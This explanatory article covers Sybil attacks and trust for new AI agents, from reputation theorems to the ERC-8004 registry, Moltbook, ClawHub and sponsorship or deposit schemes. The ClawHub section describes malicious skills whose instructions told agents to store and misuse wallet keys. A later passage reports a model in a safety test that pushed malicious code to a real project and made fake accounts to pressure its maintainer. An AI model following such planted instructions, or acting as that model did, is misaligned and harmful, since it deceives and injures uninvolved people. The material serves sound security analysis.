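An entry fee could replace the dues. If the organisers divided the fees equally among the players, the average player would get the money back. But players who left early would not, and others might stay in the game just to collect their share.

If the organisers keep the fees, a fee high enough to deter rich players can exclude poor ones. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a tenth of the players leave each round, and a given sum is worth a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. To deter a rich player from a betrayal worth 1 point, the fee would have to cost a poor player about 111 points. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 points over ten rounds, so would never join. For agents, a fee large enough to deter a well-funded fraudster could similarly exclude a student's honest project.

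Friedman and Resnick also propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one certified name in each community and doesn't learn which name the person uses there. The procedure relies on a technique called a blind signature:

1. The player makes a new keypair and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. The player sends the disguised key to the intermediary, in a request signed with the key for their real identity.
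3. The intermediary checks that this person has no certificate for the community yet, and signs the disguised key.
4. The player removes the random number, which leaves a valid signature on the new public key.

Players may still use uncertified names, but everyone defects against those, so nobody gains by switching to one. Players cooperate fully, even with certified newcomers, except when they make mistakes. The intermediary could still guess which player has which certified name by watching which one appears just after each request. Players can make this harder by waiting a random time before using their names.

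For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to principals, since an operator can copy software at will. Somebody would also have to certify the real identities in step 2. The certificate would stop a cheat from starting again, but the hotel could not use it to judge whether a first-time holder was any good at booking rooms.

### Copying the whole graph

A verifier could instead try to detect Sybil identities from the pattern of vouchers. A reputation function takes the graph of who vouches for whom and gives every agent a score. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on the agents' names. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric in its standard form.

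Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, prove that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, except for trivial ones such as a function that gives everybody the same score. With any other symmetric function, an agent can improve its position in some graphs by adding Sybil identities.

The proof imagines an attacker who ranks below a respected travel agency. The attacker makes a new keypair for every agent in the graph, including the agency, and has the copies vouch for each other exactly as the originals do. The graph now has two identical halves:

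```
originals:   A  → B  → agency     agency  → C     C  → attacker
copies:      A' → B' → agency'    agency' → C'    C' → attacker'
```

If every agent swapped places with its copy, the pattern of vouchers would stay the same. A symmetric function therefore has to give the agency and its copy equal scores, even though the attacker controls the copy.

All the signatures in the copied half are valid, because the attacker holds the keys that made them. With Ed25519, a laptop could make and sign a copy of the entire core of the PGP web of trust in well under a minute. Limiting the number of fake identities doesn't help. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem in which the attacker may add only one fake identity.

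Cheng and Friedman's result applies to a graph at a single moment. A verifier that knew when each key first appeared could prefer the older half. But an attacker can prepare a copy and wait for its keys to age, and this preference would also disadvantage honest newcomers.

The theorem doesn't apply if the verifier chooses a trust root. Suppose the hotel scores agents by the paths of vouchers from its own key. An attacker can add a copy of the hotel's node to the graph, but the hotel still starts from its original node. If no voucher leads from the original half of the graph into the copied half, every copy scores zero. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers break the symmetry in a similar way.

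### Two links of capacity 10

A trust root can also limit what an attacker gains from genuine vouchers if each voucher has a capacity, which is the most trust it can carry. An agent's score is then the maximum flow from the hotel, meaning the most trust that can reach the agent if no voucher exceeds its capacity and no agent along the way passes on more than it receives.

Suppose an attacker fools two honest agents, and each gives one of the attacker's identities a voucher with capacity 10. Behind those two identities, the attacker creates a thousand more, with vouchers of enormous capacity between them. Let S be the set of all the attacker's identities. The trust that an identity s keeps is

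f(s) = flow into s − flow out of s.

Now add this up over all of S. A flow between two of the attacker's identities counts once as an outflow and once as an inflow, so it cancels. Only the flows between the attacker and the honest agents remain:

total kept in S = flow from honest agents into S − flow from S back to honest agents ≤ 10 + 10 = 20.

The limit is the same whether the attacker has two identities or two million. To raise it, the attacker has to fool another honest agent or get a larger voucher from one of the two already fooled.

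This limit applies to all the identities together. If the hotel scores them one at a time, each calculation reuses the same two links, and every identity can score 20. A hotel that held a room without a deposit for any agent with a score of 20 could then lose a thousand rooms to one attacker. To prevent this, the hotel has to reduce the links' capacities by the amount of trust it has already extended.

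An agent can also rise in the ranking without raising its own score. Suppose the hotel vouches for agent V with capacity 5 and for agent W with capacity 3, and V vouches for W with capacity 4. Under maximum flow, W scores 7 and V scores 5. If V withdraws its voucher, W drops to 3 and V ranks first. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as sybilproof for scores but not for ranks. PathRank, which uses only the best path to each agent, is sybilproof for both. If W's best path goes through V, V already ranks higher than W and gains nothing by cutting the path.

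In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the flow limit to payments instead of vouchers. They collected 66 million payments made over 157 days through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. To rate a new provider for a buyer, they start with the providers the buyer already pays, find other buyers who pay them, and see who else those buyers pay. The amounts paid serve as capacities. An attacker can't forge a payment from the buyer, so no provider's maximum flow can exceed what the buyer has spent with known providers. The attacker's fake buyers also have to pay those providers before any flow can reach the attacker.

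This strict version leaves many providers tied, so Ramji and colleagues also tried looser ones. In the best of these, the top-ranked provider was the one the buyer chose next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, compared with 0.9% under a standard method that counts shared customers. The sums are still small, because the average buyer in the full data set spent about 37 dollars, and 20% of that is about 7.50 dollars. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays.

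The flow limit also applies to honest newcomers. If nobody on the hotel's side of the graph has a link to a newcomer, the newcomer scores zero, the same as an unconnected Sybil identity. Anduin likewise gives no rating to a provider that shares no customers with the buyer's known providers.

### SybilGuard and real social networks

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) limits how many fake identities a verifier accepts by relying on the scarcity of links between honest users and an attacker. A link in its graph means that two people know and trust each other in real life. An attacker can create identities freely but has to win a real person's trust to get an "attack edge", a link between an honest user and one of the attacker's identities.

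Each user sets a fixed random rule that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. A route starts at a user and follows these rules for w steps. In the simplest version, a verifier accepts a stranger if the stranger's route meets the verifier's. In a simulated network of a million users, the routes of 95% of pairs met within 1,906 steps. Two random samples of 1,906 users from a million would share 3.6 users on average, so routes this short are likely to meet.

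A fake identity's route must cross an attack edge before it can meet a route that stays among honest users. Because the rules are fixed, all routes that cross the same attack edge into the honest region follow the same path afterwards. They can differ only in how many steps they took to reach the edge, so the verifier can limit the number it accepts through each edge to w. With g attack edges, it accepts at most g × w fake identities. Each user follows several routes and takes a majority vote, in case some stray into the attacker's region.

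In the simulation, 99.8% of honest users still had this protection with 2,500 attack edges, or about 100 attackers with 25 friends each. But with that many attack edges, the limit allows nearly 4.8 million fake identities in a network with a million honest users. It guarantees an honest majority only up to about 524 attack edges.

SybilGuard also assumes that social networks are "fast mixing", which means that someone wandering at random from friend to friend would soon reach any part of the network, with probabilities that hardly depend on the starting point. Yu and colleagues tested their method only on computer-generated networks, because the public data sets were too small.

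Honest users in real networks often don't form a single community. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard with three later methods on a network of two 256-member groups, each with many internal links and few links to the other. Starting from a trusted member of one group, all four methods ranked nearly all of that group above the other. The methods had detected the trusted member's community, which is useful for finding fakes only if all honest users belong to it.

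Many social networks consist of several communities with few links between them. Viswanath and colleagues found that a verifier in such a network has difficulty telling honest users in another community from fake ones. They also showed that an attacker could do great damage with a few links to carefully chosen users. Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu later found that attacks from the edges of a network can also defeat this kind of verification, according to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026).

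AI agents would probably fit SybilGuard's assumptions less well than people do. A company's agents might vouch often for each other and seldom for outsiders, which would make them look like an attacker's region to everyone else. An attacker could also get attack edges more easily. SybilGuard assumes that real friendships take effort to form, but an attacker could send thousands of voucher requests a day to an agent that grants them automatically.

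### Unsolved, or impossible without a price?

Every way around these theorems requires either knowledge from outside the vouchers or a burden on someone. A verifier can get around Douceur's result with an authority that certifies that parties are separate, or in theory with resource tests that everyone takes at once. Under Friedman and Resnick's theorem, newcomers must pay dues or a fee unless an intermediary restricts each person to one name. A verifier can get around Cheng and Friedman's theorem by choosing a trust root, which can be its own experience.

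Choosing a root is the easiest of these options, since the hotel needs nobody's permission to rely on a trade association it has worked with for years. But a root helps only agents that someone connected to it will vouch for. Other agents still have to find such a contact or pay. *AgentValve* (2026), a payment design for AI markets, combines the two by having trust roots grant new agents their first capacity as a kind of market entry cost.

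The hotel therefore can't judge a complete stranger from vouchers alone without someone giving something up, so it is misleading to call the cold start "unsolved", as if a better formula might fix it. Cheng and Friedman's proof rules out such a formula for any score that treats all agents alike. A score that favours some agents needs a reason to do so, and that reason has to come from something other than the vouchers.

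How much of the gains from cooperation must be lost is still an open question. Friedman and Resnick calculated a minimum loss of about 5% for their game when a tenth of the players leave each round. That figure depends on equal stakes and a truthful public record, and agent markets have neither. Better design can still reduce the damage from manipulation. For example, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system with a strong mathematical guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions.

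Someone other than the newcomer can also take on the risk. An established agent could vouch for the newcomer and risk its own standing, or the hotel could accept a small first booking without a deposit and bear the loss if the guest never arrives.

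## What happened when anyone could register an agent and rate it?

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to register an AI agent in a public registry, and almost anyone has been able to rate one. A hotel contacted by an unknown booking agent can look it up there. The registry follows ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement. It stores programs called smart contracts, which run when somebody sends them a transaction and pays a small fee. Users appear on the ledger as addresses, usually called wallets, which are derived from their public keys. ERC-8004 has no trust root, charges nothing beyond the transaction fee and lets one party hold any number of wallets, so the theorems on cheap identities predict that its ratings will be easy to fake.

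### Three registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for agents to find and trust each other across company boundaries. It has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services, such as A2A or MCP endpoints. Whoever owns the token owns the identity and can sell it. Ratings attach to the agent's number, so a buyer also gets the agent's reputation and can run different software under the same number.

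In the Reputation Registry, a rating consists of a number, up to two tags that name what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with evidence, such as a payment record. The contract rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner and operators and accepts them from everyone else. In the first draft, the agent had to authorise customers before they could rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule but included a warning that Sybil attacks were still possible. The deployed contract omits the rule. It would have stopped strangers from lowering the rating of an agent they had never dealt with, but an owner could still have authorised fake customers to praise the agent.

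The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation.

There is no official score. The contract's summary function returns a plain average of the ratings from whichever reviewers the caller lists, and the standard leaves others to work out who belongs on that list. The hotel therefore has to judge the agent's unknown reviewers instead of the agent itself.

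### 173,473 registrations

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. Besides Ethereum itself, they covered BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, which run the same kind of contracts for lower fees. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three. For the other two registries, their main figures are:

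| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

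Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed at least one service. The share with a working service is probably lower. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but the classification relies on what the file declares, and a declared address may not work.

Most of the rest were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BSC. BSC's files were in better order mostly because of copying. There, and in a few cases on other chains, 49,187 agents shared the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

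*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents in the registry, which all joined within 7.7 hours on 29 January. About ten weeks later, 394 wallets owned all of them. Only 2,144 of the agents had a link to a file, and Liu could retrieve and read only 72 of the files.

A placeholder can be honest, since someone may reserve an identity and build the agent later, although Xiong and colleagues found that owners who didn't add a file within a day rarely did so later. Mass registration can be innocent too. A wallet associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, so it was probably registering agents for its users. The hotel can reasonably conclude that a registry entry is almost no evidence that a working agent exists, but not that whoever made the entry is dishonest.

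### Moving a score for less than a cent

The ratings have a more basic problem than fake reviewers, because the numbers don't all measure the same thing. The standard deliberately lets developers use the same field for star ratings, response times, revenue in dollars or yes/no answers. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. Filtering by tag helps only partly. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers rated from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a 5 could be a perfect score or a very low one.

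The field also accepts almost any number, positive or negative, up to 10³⁸. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker who wants the average to be t can get there with a single rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. An attacker could bring that average to zero with a single rating of about −155,000, or lift a bad agent to the top with a large enough positive one. On Base, a rating cost a median of $0.0027. Among agents there with traceable income, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much.

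A competent developer could block this attack by ignoring values outside the range 0 to 100. An attacker would then need more ratings, but on Base, forty ratings of 100 cost about 11 cents and would raise the average of an agent with ten ratings from 50 to 90. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average and limiting each reviewer's weight. The limit matters because one wallet on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. But an attacker could get around a per-wallet limit by making more wallets.

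Few ratings come with any sign that the reviewer used the agent. On every chain, at least 95% of the ratings that Xiong and colleagues classified had neither a payment record nor a link to a task. They also checked whether reviewers had made payments they didn't mention. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever made a payment in the form x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, so the missing payments don't prove that the reviews are invented, but the hotel has no way to tell invented reviews from real ones.

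If the ratings measured quality, agents rated highly on one blockchain should tend to be rated highly on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, and the two sets of scores had almost no correlation (0.05). Nearly all the BSC scores were between 90 and 100, which makes a correlation harder to detect but also makes the scores of little use for choosing between agents.

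### Who paid for the reviewers' first transaction?

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who might be one party by tracing how their wallets were first funded. A new wallet can't do anything until someone sends it a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. They recorded who sent each reviewer's wallet its first funds, then who had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged any two reviewers whose trails led back to the same wallet, on one chain or across several. They excluded smart contracts as funders because many unrelated people can receive funds through the same contract.

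The same objection applies to some ordinary wallets. Many people buy their first coins at an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues don't mention removing exchanges' wallets. Following the trail back several steps makes the problem worse, because each step is another chance to reach an exchange. A platform that pays its new users' first fees would also make honest strangers look like one party.

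Their own data may contain such errors. On Base, 770 ratings declared a proof of payment, and 713 of these (92.6%) came from flagged reviewers, the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the declared proofs don't show whether a rating is genuine, because the registry doesn't check them. But they also traced 669 of the proofs to real payments, nearly all into the escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. Since only 57 of the 770 ratings came from unflagged reviewers, at least 612 of the ratings with real payments came from flagged ones. Some of those reviewers may have paid their own agents, or copied the details of other people's payments from the public ledger. Others may have been paying customers whose wallets had a common funder for an innocent reason.

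The method can also miss coordinated reviewers, for example when someone funds wallets through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues examined these cases separately and found that one operator had used a contract to fund 80 wallets on Base. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Independent customers would be unlikely to behave this way.

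On BSC, the conclusion hardly depends on the disputed flags. Twenty wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that chain. When one of these wallets rated an agent, it did so about eight times on average. The exact share of coordinated reviewers is uncertain, especially on Base, but there is strong evidence that a few operators produced much of the feedback.

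Their motive is less clear. On Ethereum the pattern looks like promotion. Flagged ratings affected 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a service, the ones a customer would be most likely to consider. Among those that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points. On BSC, the flagged ratings had pulled scores down by nine or ten points, and the large group most often gave a score of 70, so promotion seems unlikely there. Someone may have been testing software or trying to make the registry look busy.

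The paper's figures are also inconsistent in places. The abstract gives the shares of rated agents left with no ratings as 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8%, while a table in the main text gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%. The differences don't change the result, but the percentages are best read as approximate.

### From 170,000 to more than two million

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's identities on different chains, put the total at about 200,000 agents on more than 23 chains in spring 2026. Registrations then rose steeply in the autumn. Lehmann's running count in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (2026) stood at 1,172,447 in late November, across a list of chains that excludes BSC. Only 87,754 of those agents, or 7.5%, had a valid file that could be retrieved. In May, the share was about 28% for Ethereum and Base combined, based on figures from Xiong and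 colleagues.

A little-known data company, ASPERN, covers more chains. Its counts are the highest:

| | Undated, before late October | Late October | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 588,846 | 1,684,273 | 2,361,344 |
| Distinct owners | 360,982 | 1,427,946 | 2,067,164 |
| Ratings | Not given | 817,827 | 912,753 |
| Share of ratings by the ten busiest addresses | Not given | 38% | 34% |

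ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, from late October, reports almost 1.1 million more registrations than the undated count in its *Where agents are being paid*, but only 6,400 more with a readable file. ASPERN counts only what it has read so far, so part of the increase could come from catching up with older registrations, and it may have been slower to read the files. Still, the gap is so large that most of the new entries were probably empty.

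In May, 1% of the wallets on Ethereum owned 58.5% of its agents. By December, nearly every registration had its own owner wallet. This doesn't show that two million people took part, because a script can create a new wallet for each registration as easily as it can reuse an old one.

Ratings remained scarce. According to ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, about 10% of registered agents had any rating in early December, and 92% of those had only one rater. ASPERN also contacted 2,520 of the machines that agents had listed as their hosts. Of these, 756 responded and 369 reported success. Counting only those 369 as working would be too strict, because a service that charges through x402 correctly answers a first request with a demand for payment, which doesn't count as success.

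### What an empty registry can and cannot show

Other researchers found the same lack of use. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who found many registrations but few agents with much evidence behind them. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, counted about 34,000 agents on Ethereum by 9 June. Around 95% had never received feedback, and only 35 had received it from more than four addresses.

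OB-David also found that most feedback came from ordinary wallets and little from registered agents, and inferred that people still did most of the rating. The inference is weak because an agent can hold the key to an ordinary wallet, and nothing on the ledger distinguishes it from a person. One reader objected that agents may deal with each other elsewhere without leaving a trace on Ethereum. OB-David largely agreed, and added that Ethereum's high fees make it a poor place to look for such activity.

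These counts therefore cover only what people wrote into the registries, and agents may be building trust in places nobody has counted. The counts also come from a young system with few real customers. In a busy market, genuine ratings might outnumber fake ones, but people would also have more reason to fake ratings.

The data also don't show how much of the trouble comes from open entry. Finding out would require comparing the registry, over the same months, with a similar one that charged a deposit or checked its members. Xiong and colleagues also didn't try to establish whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score. Their study does show that the attacks described in theory are cheap on a real system, and that somebody carried out something very similar within four months. Evidence that strangers acted on a false reputation has to come from places where agents and their owners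 were installing each other's software.

### Moltbook: a name and an API key

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents where one member proposed isnad chains, opened in the same week as ERC-8004. To sign up an agent, its owner sent it a link to a page of instructions, which the agent followed to register a name and receive an API key. The owner then claimed the agent by posting a code on X.

An identity on Moltbook therefore consisted of a secret string and an X account that had once posted a code. The site had no way to check that an AI was writing the posts. In February 2026, Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had left its database open. Anyone who found it could read roughly 1.5 million API keys and post as any agent. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz. If the agents had signed their posts, the site would have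 needed to store only their public keys, not secrets that let anyone post as them.

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing limited how fast an owner could add more. A hundred approving replies to a post could therefore all have come from one person's agents.

### ClawHub: downloads as a reputation

Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and got their skills from ClawHub, the new name for the library that Rufio had scanned. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. A skill is mostly a set of instructions that the agent reads and follows with its owner's permissions, so a malicious one can do anything the agent can.

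The weather skill that Rufio caught sending API keys to an outside website was one of many. In early February the security company Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked were malicious, and it attributed 335 of these to a single campaign. Here too, one party was probably behind what looked like many independent publishers.

Users had little besides a skill's popularity to judge it by, and the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed that popularity could be faked. O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" with hidden but harmless code that only reported back when it ran. ClawHub counted repeated download requests without checking who sent them, so O'Reilly used a script to push the count above 4,000, which made the skill the most popular in the library. Developers in seven countries then ran it. The demonstration shows that real users will run a stranger's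 code when its popularity is faked, but it doesn't measure how much the ranking influenced them, since some may have chosen the skill for its name.

The security company Straiker described a more elaborate case later that month. A Moltbook account called BobVonNeumann, presented as an AI agent, recommended a skill to other agents. The skill, which the same party had published on ClawHub, was advertised as a market where agents could hire each other. Its instructions were to store the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet in plain text, buy a worthless token called $BOB, and send payments through a server the attacker controlled. The publisher also offered an image-making skill that appeared harmless, which Straiker thought was meant to make the publisher look credible.

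Signatures would not have helped much here, because the posts and skills really did come from BobVonNeumann. Agents had no independent reason to believe BobVonNeumann, only its own posts and its second product. Nobody has established how many agents followed the instructions, or whether an AI or a person wrote the posts.

Both sites have since changed. In February, OpenClaw's developers began checking ClawHub's skills with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, and warned that it would not catch everything. Malicious skills can consist of ordinary sentences, which virus scanners were not designed to judge. ClawHub's users now depend partly on VirusTotal's verdicts, which makes VirusTotal something like a trust root for the library. In March, Meta bought Moltbook and hired its founders.

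### A model that made its own accounts

In the cases so far, a person could have set up all the false identities. Agents can also approach strangers without any registry or forum. Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that agents from a platform called iLands filled inboxes around the world with messages in September 2026, doing useless tasks and then begging for money.

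An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, went further. The institute described it in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It then created fake accounts and used them to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

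For the maintainer, this was a small Sybil attack. SybilGuard relied on the effort of winning a real person's trust to limit attackers. A model that can open accounts and write a different plausible message from each one also reduces that effort.

The institute had given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally restrict its use for hacking, which made the behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. One incident can't show how often a model would do this when its owner hadn't asked for anything like it.

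The institute also replayed the scenario to find out whether the model had misunderstood it. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real maintainers.

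## What can stand in for a track record when an agent is new?

Fake ratings cost so little that a hotel can't rely on ratings alone when an unknown booking agent asks for a room. It can ask for a sponsor it already knows who will answer for the agent. It can demand a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats, or start with a job so small that a loss would hardly matter. It can also cap its possible losses without deciding whether the agent is honest. Each of these measures places a burden on someone, and an attacker can get around each in a different way.

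### A sponsor answers for the agent

A travel agency that the hotel has worked with for years could sign a voucher for the newcomer and promise to pay for any room the newcomer books and abandons. The hotel then has to judge only the agency. The agency carries the risk, so it will probably want a fee or some control over the agent. The promise to pay matters more than the signature, because an agency that loses nothing when its agents cheat has little reason to check them, and attackers will look for the sponsor that checks least. An attacker who steals the agency's signing key can sponsor any number of agents until the hotel hears of the theft.

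Many newcomers know no such agency. A weaker kind of sponsorship requires only that a real person stand behind the agent. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe how this could work without revealing who the person is:

1. A person shows an issuer that they are real, for example by appearing in person or presenting a passport. The issuer gives each person at most one credential.
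2. When the person's agent signs up with the hotel, the person sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the person holds a valid credential that they have not yet used at this hotel.
3. The hotel records a pseudonym for the person. The pseudonym stays the same at this hotel but differs everywhere else, so neither the issuer nor other hotels can use it to follow the person.

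An operator with a thousand agents then has a thousand keys but only one pseudonym. If one agent does harm and the operator fails to put it right, the hotel can suspend the pseudonym, and all thousand agents lose their backing. The limit is looser with several issuers, which Adler and colleagues favour so that none has too much power. If the hotel accepts five issuers, an attacker can get five pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues also concede that the credential doesn't identify the principal, so a hotel that wants damages can't tell from it whom to sue.

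Adler and colleagues argue that a credential system could work even if it is voluntary. Agents with trustworthy principals would want to show their credentials, so verifiers would come to suspect agents that showed none. This reasoning holds only if honest people can easily get a credential. By their figures, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and these people's agents would look suspicious for no good reason.

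The company World, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already offers something similar for agents. According to Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents, an agent's operator first has their eyes scanned by a device called an Orb to confirm they are a unique human. The operator then registers the agent's wallet in a public contract called AgentBook. The search service Exa uses this to ration free access. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, each verified human gets 100 free requests a month, shared among all the agents they back, and after that the agents pay.

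World also ran a public trial with 500 free hats, limited to one per verified human. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders, and Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that nobody got extra hats by creating extra agents. The trial shows that a shop can set limits per person instead of per key. It is weak evidence of security, because a free hat gives attackers little reason to try to get around the limit.

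An attacker can buy or borrow other people's credentials. In 2023, when World was still called Worldcoin, Gizmodo relayed a report that buyers in China were paying as little as 30 dollars for the iris data of people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. Worldcoin replied that people were selling verified accounts, not iris scans, but the difference matters little to a hotel checking credentials. At that price, credentials from a thousand people would cost 30,000 dollars. That is far too much to spend to get hats, but it might be worth it for concert tickets or loans.

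World lets the original owner reclaim an account with a second scan, so someone who buys an account can't be sure of keeping it. In a blog post quoted by The Block, the company acknowledged that its precautions are not a complete safeguard. Reclaiming also doesn't stop people from willingly lending their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot.

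Honest newcomers may find the scan a lot to ask for a first booking. World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* reports that regulators in several countries, including Spain, Brazil and Kenya, have banned World or taken action against it.

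### Projects that admit contributors by voucher

Open-source software projects have tried sponsorship by people who know the newcomer's work. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and volunteers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch in February 2026 in response to poor changes made with AI. In the project's description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), he explains that the effort of understanding a codebase well enough to change it used to keep out many unqualified people, but AI tools now produce plausible but very poor changes with almost no effort.

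A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file with one account name on each line. A minus sign in front of a name means the project has "denounced" that person. When somebody proposes a change on the code-hosting site GitHub, a script looks up the account and can close the proposal if the name isn't on the list. Collaborators add a name by writing "vouch" in a comment. Hashimoto's announcement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Vouch*, leaves the criteria to each project.

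The main drawback for honest newcomers is that they have to attract a collaborator's attention before anyone looks at their work. The project may also lose good work. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes the burden on maintainers but also reports that an agent from the security company Aisle found three flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A project that closed all proposals from strangers would turn away a first fix from such an agent along with the junk.

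Vouch's lists contain no signatures. They name GitHub accounts, so anyone who takes over an account inherits its vouched status. The file format also has no field for who vouched for an account, so a collaborator who vouches carelessly risks little unless somebody searches the file's history.

Projects can read each other's lists, but then an attacker only has to win over the least careful project in the group. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by the developer rosslazer, describes a program that goes further by collecting every such list on GitHub and computing one score for each user. It gives more weight to vouches from projects with more "stars", GitHub's measure of popularity. The next step is to let projects approve contributors automatically based on the score. A maintainer who vouched for someone's work on one project would then help admit that person to projects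 the maintainer has never seen. An attacker could also set up projects, inflate their stars and vouch for itself, much as owners of fake wallets do in the ERC-8004 registry.

### A deposit that misconduct forfeits

An agent that knows nobody can still put up money. It locks up a deposit and loses it if a judge finds that it cheated. Let g be the agent's gain from cheating, p the probability that the judge detects the fraud and rules against the agent, D the deposit, and V the value of the future business the agent would lose. If the agent keeps what it stole, its average profit from cheating is

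g − p(D + V),

so the deposit removes the profit when

D ≥ g/p − V.

V is close to zero for a newcomer, because the newcomer has no customers to lose and can return under a new key. Suppose a booking agent could take a traveller's 200-euro prepayment and never reserve the room. If the judge always catches this, a deposit of 200 euros is enough. The deposit must be 400 euros if the judge catches half of all cases, and 2,000 euros if the judge catches one in ten.

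An agent that posts a deposit can still profit by cheating many customers at once. If fifty travellers each see the same 400-euro deposit and prepay 200 euros, the agent can take 10,000 euros and forfeit 400. The deposit therefore has to cover all of the agent's open deals together, and somebody has to keep a shared count of them.

An honest agent loses the use of its money and occasionally the money itself. If the judge wrongly convicts a share q of honest jobs, a deposit of g/p costs an honest agent an average of

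q × g/p

per job. With g at 200 euros, p at 50% and q at 1%, that comes to 4 euros per booking, which could be a large part of the agent's commission. A bigger deposit can make up for a judge who misses many frauds, but it also makes every wrongful conviction more expensive. What matters most is how much more often the judge convicts cheats than honest agents.

Code can settle a case when it can detect the misconduct, such as when an agent promised a payment by Friday and the ledger shows none. If the work can be repeated, one of ERC-8004's validators could judge it by redoing it with their own money at stake. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) calls this "stake-secured re-execution". It suits a calculation much better than a dispute over whether a hotel room was clean.

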